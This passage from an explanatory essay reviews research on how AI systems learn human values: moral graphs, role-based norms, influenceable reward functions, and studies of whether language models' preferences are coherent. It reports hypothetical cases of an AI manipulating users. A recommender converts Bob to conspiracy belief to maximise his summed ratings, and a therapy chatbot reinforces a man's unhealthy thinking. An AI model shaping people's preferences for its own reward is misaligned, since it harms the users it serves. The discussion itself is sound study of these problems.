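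This kind of caution suits cases where one of the standards is a safety rule. It would not help Ruth's assistant, which would still favor the vague draft, because that draft's worst outcome is worth 1 to her and the candid draft's worst outcome is worth 0. The assistant can tell from the distribution that something beyond the text of the reply matters to Ruth, but not what it is.

Another option is to ask people which contexts matter. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject averaging because it discards what people know about when each value applies and favours common opinions over wiser ones. They define a value as the things a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice, provided the person sees attending to them as part of living well and not just as a means to an end. Under this definition, "honesty" splits into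 several values. One person who calls herself honest attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how the listener might misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself.

In their trial, a chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive questions put to an AI system, such as a request for advice about abortion. It summarised each person's answer as a "values card". Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given context, and these judgements formed a network called a moral graph. About 89% of participants said the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value wisest.

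These figures are evidence that people accept the procedure, but not that the cards describe how people choose. What people say they attend to may match their conduct no better than their answers to other questionnaires do. The chatbot also words the cards, so a participant may be agreeing to a value she had never put that way before. But the method does not assume that a person's values fit together, and its results are open to inspection. Ruth, for example, could read the card about candour with friends and say whether it applies to her manager.

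Like Slovic and Krantz, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences and cannot always rank their options. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent. Giving each country a single score would imply that she prefers one or is indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy preferences, and that the people affected negotiate those norms.

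This lets designers avoid some of the hardest questions about Ruth. Expense software could have a rule against claiming miles that nobody drove, and it would not matter whether she values the extra money. But that rule does not help a general assistant decide how candidly to write to her manager, so the assistant would still need some model of what she wants. Negotiated norms can also be bargains between organised interests, as laws often are.

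All of these designs treat the learner as an observer, but an AI system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob rates being shown the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. After three showings his ratings add up to +100, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him. The paper argues that recommender systems trained over time to maximise clicks have a similar incentive.

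Using only Bob's original ratings would not solve the problem if he already believed in conspiracy theories, because the system would keep showing them to him. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging this thinking, although he might otherwise have come to question it.

Mathematics alone does not show which influence is legitimate. If the recommender had offered Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, and most people would be glad he took them. On the latent-variable view, there could be a fact about whether a system had uncovered Bob's values or distorted them. On the context-bound view, a conspiracy video is one more event that shapes his responses, and nothing settles whether the earlier or the later Bob should decide.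 Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a friend's changing wishes to follow.

### Language models as value learners

Large language models learn from text that huge numbers of people wrote, and developers often then adjust them with RLHF. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the models' preferences were fairly coherent, although one might expect a jumble if the people behind the data had context-bound values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented the pairs in both orders and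 fitted a statistical model much like Bradley–Terry, except that each outcome's value could vary from one choice to the next.

The larger the language model, the better a single set of values predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with 25% for random answers. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Larger models' rankings also resembled one another more closely, which the paper tentatively attributes to overlap in their training data. Some of the implied values were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

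*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives by nationality with GPT-4o. When the model had to lean one way or the other, it favoured some countries. When it was also given a neutral option, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. The paper also tested five leading models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's responses by more than a typical difference between countries. In a simulated hiring task, models' ratings of cover letters with different cultural styles changed when the models had to explain their reasoning first.

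The two sets of results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used one format and combined the two orders, so a model whose answer depended on the order counted as having a weak preference. Khan and colleagues varied the format itself. A model can therefore be consistent within a format but inconsistent between formats, just as the students' prices for keyboards and wine were orderly but depended on an arbitrary number.

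GPT-4o's neutral answers do not show that it values all lives equally, since developers may have trained it to give the polite answer to such questions. Mazeika and colleagues expect a model to deny favouring one nationality when asked directly. But the forced choices may exaggerate slight associations with country names, which could still produce a perfectly consistent ranking. Deciding which format reveals the model's real preference requires assuming which answers are errors, as it did with Ruth. Both groups tested models that were current in early 2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones.

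Even a clear answer about the models would not settle what human values are like, because training can create order that was not in the data. The algorithm learned from Ruth's choices to rank the vague draft first and the candid one second. That ranking has no cycles, but Ruth does not hold it in either context. A chatbot trained to follow it could easily pass a test of coherence. Mixing many people's views can also create order, just as national averages agree closely even when individuals do not.

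Erratic answers from a model would not show that people are erratic. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries would, and compared the responses with survey results from those countries. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers 6.1 times as much as countries' answers differed from one another, or 1.9 times as much with optimised prompts. Some of the models' sensitivity to format may therefore come from how they process questions.

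Researchers could use artificial data to test how much of a model's coherence comes from training. They could generate text and choices from invented people who each have one ranking for every occasion, and from others who have unrelated rankings for friends, work and strangers. They would then train a model on each set and give both the test that Mazeika and colleagues used. If the second model were as coherent as the first, coherence in a language model would not be evidence that the people who wrote its training text have unified values.
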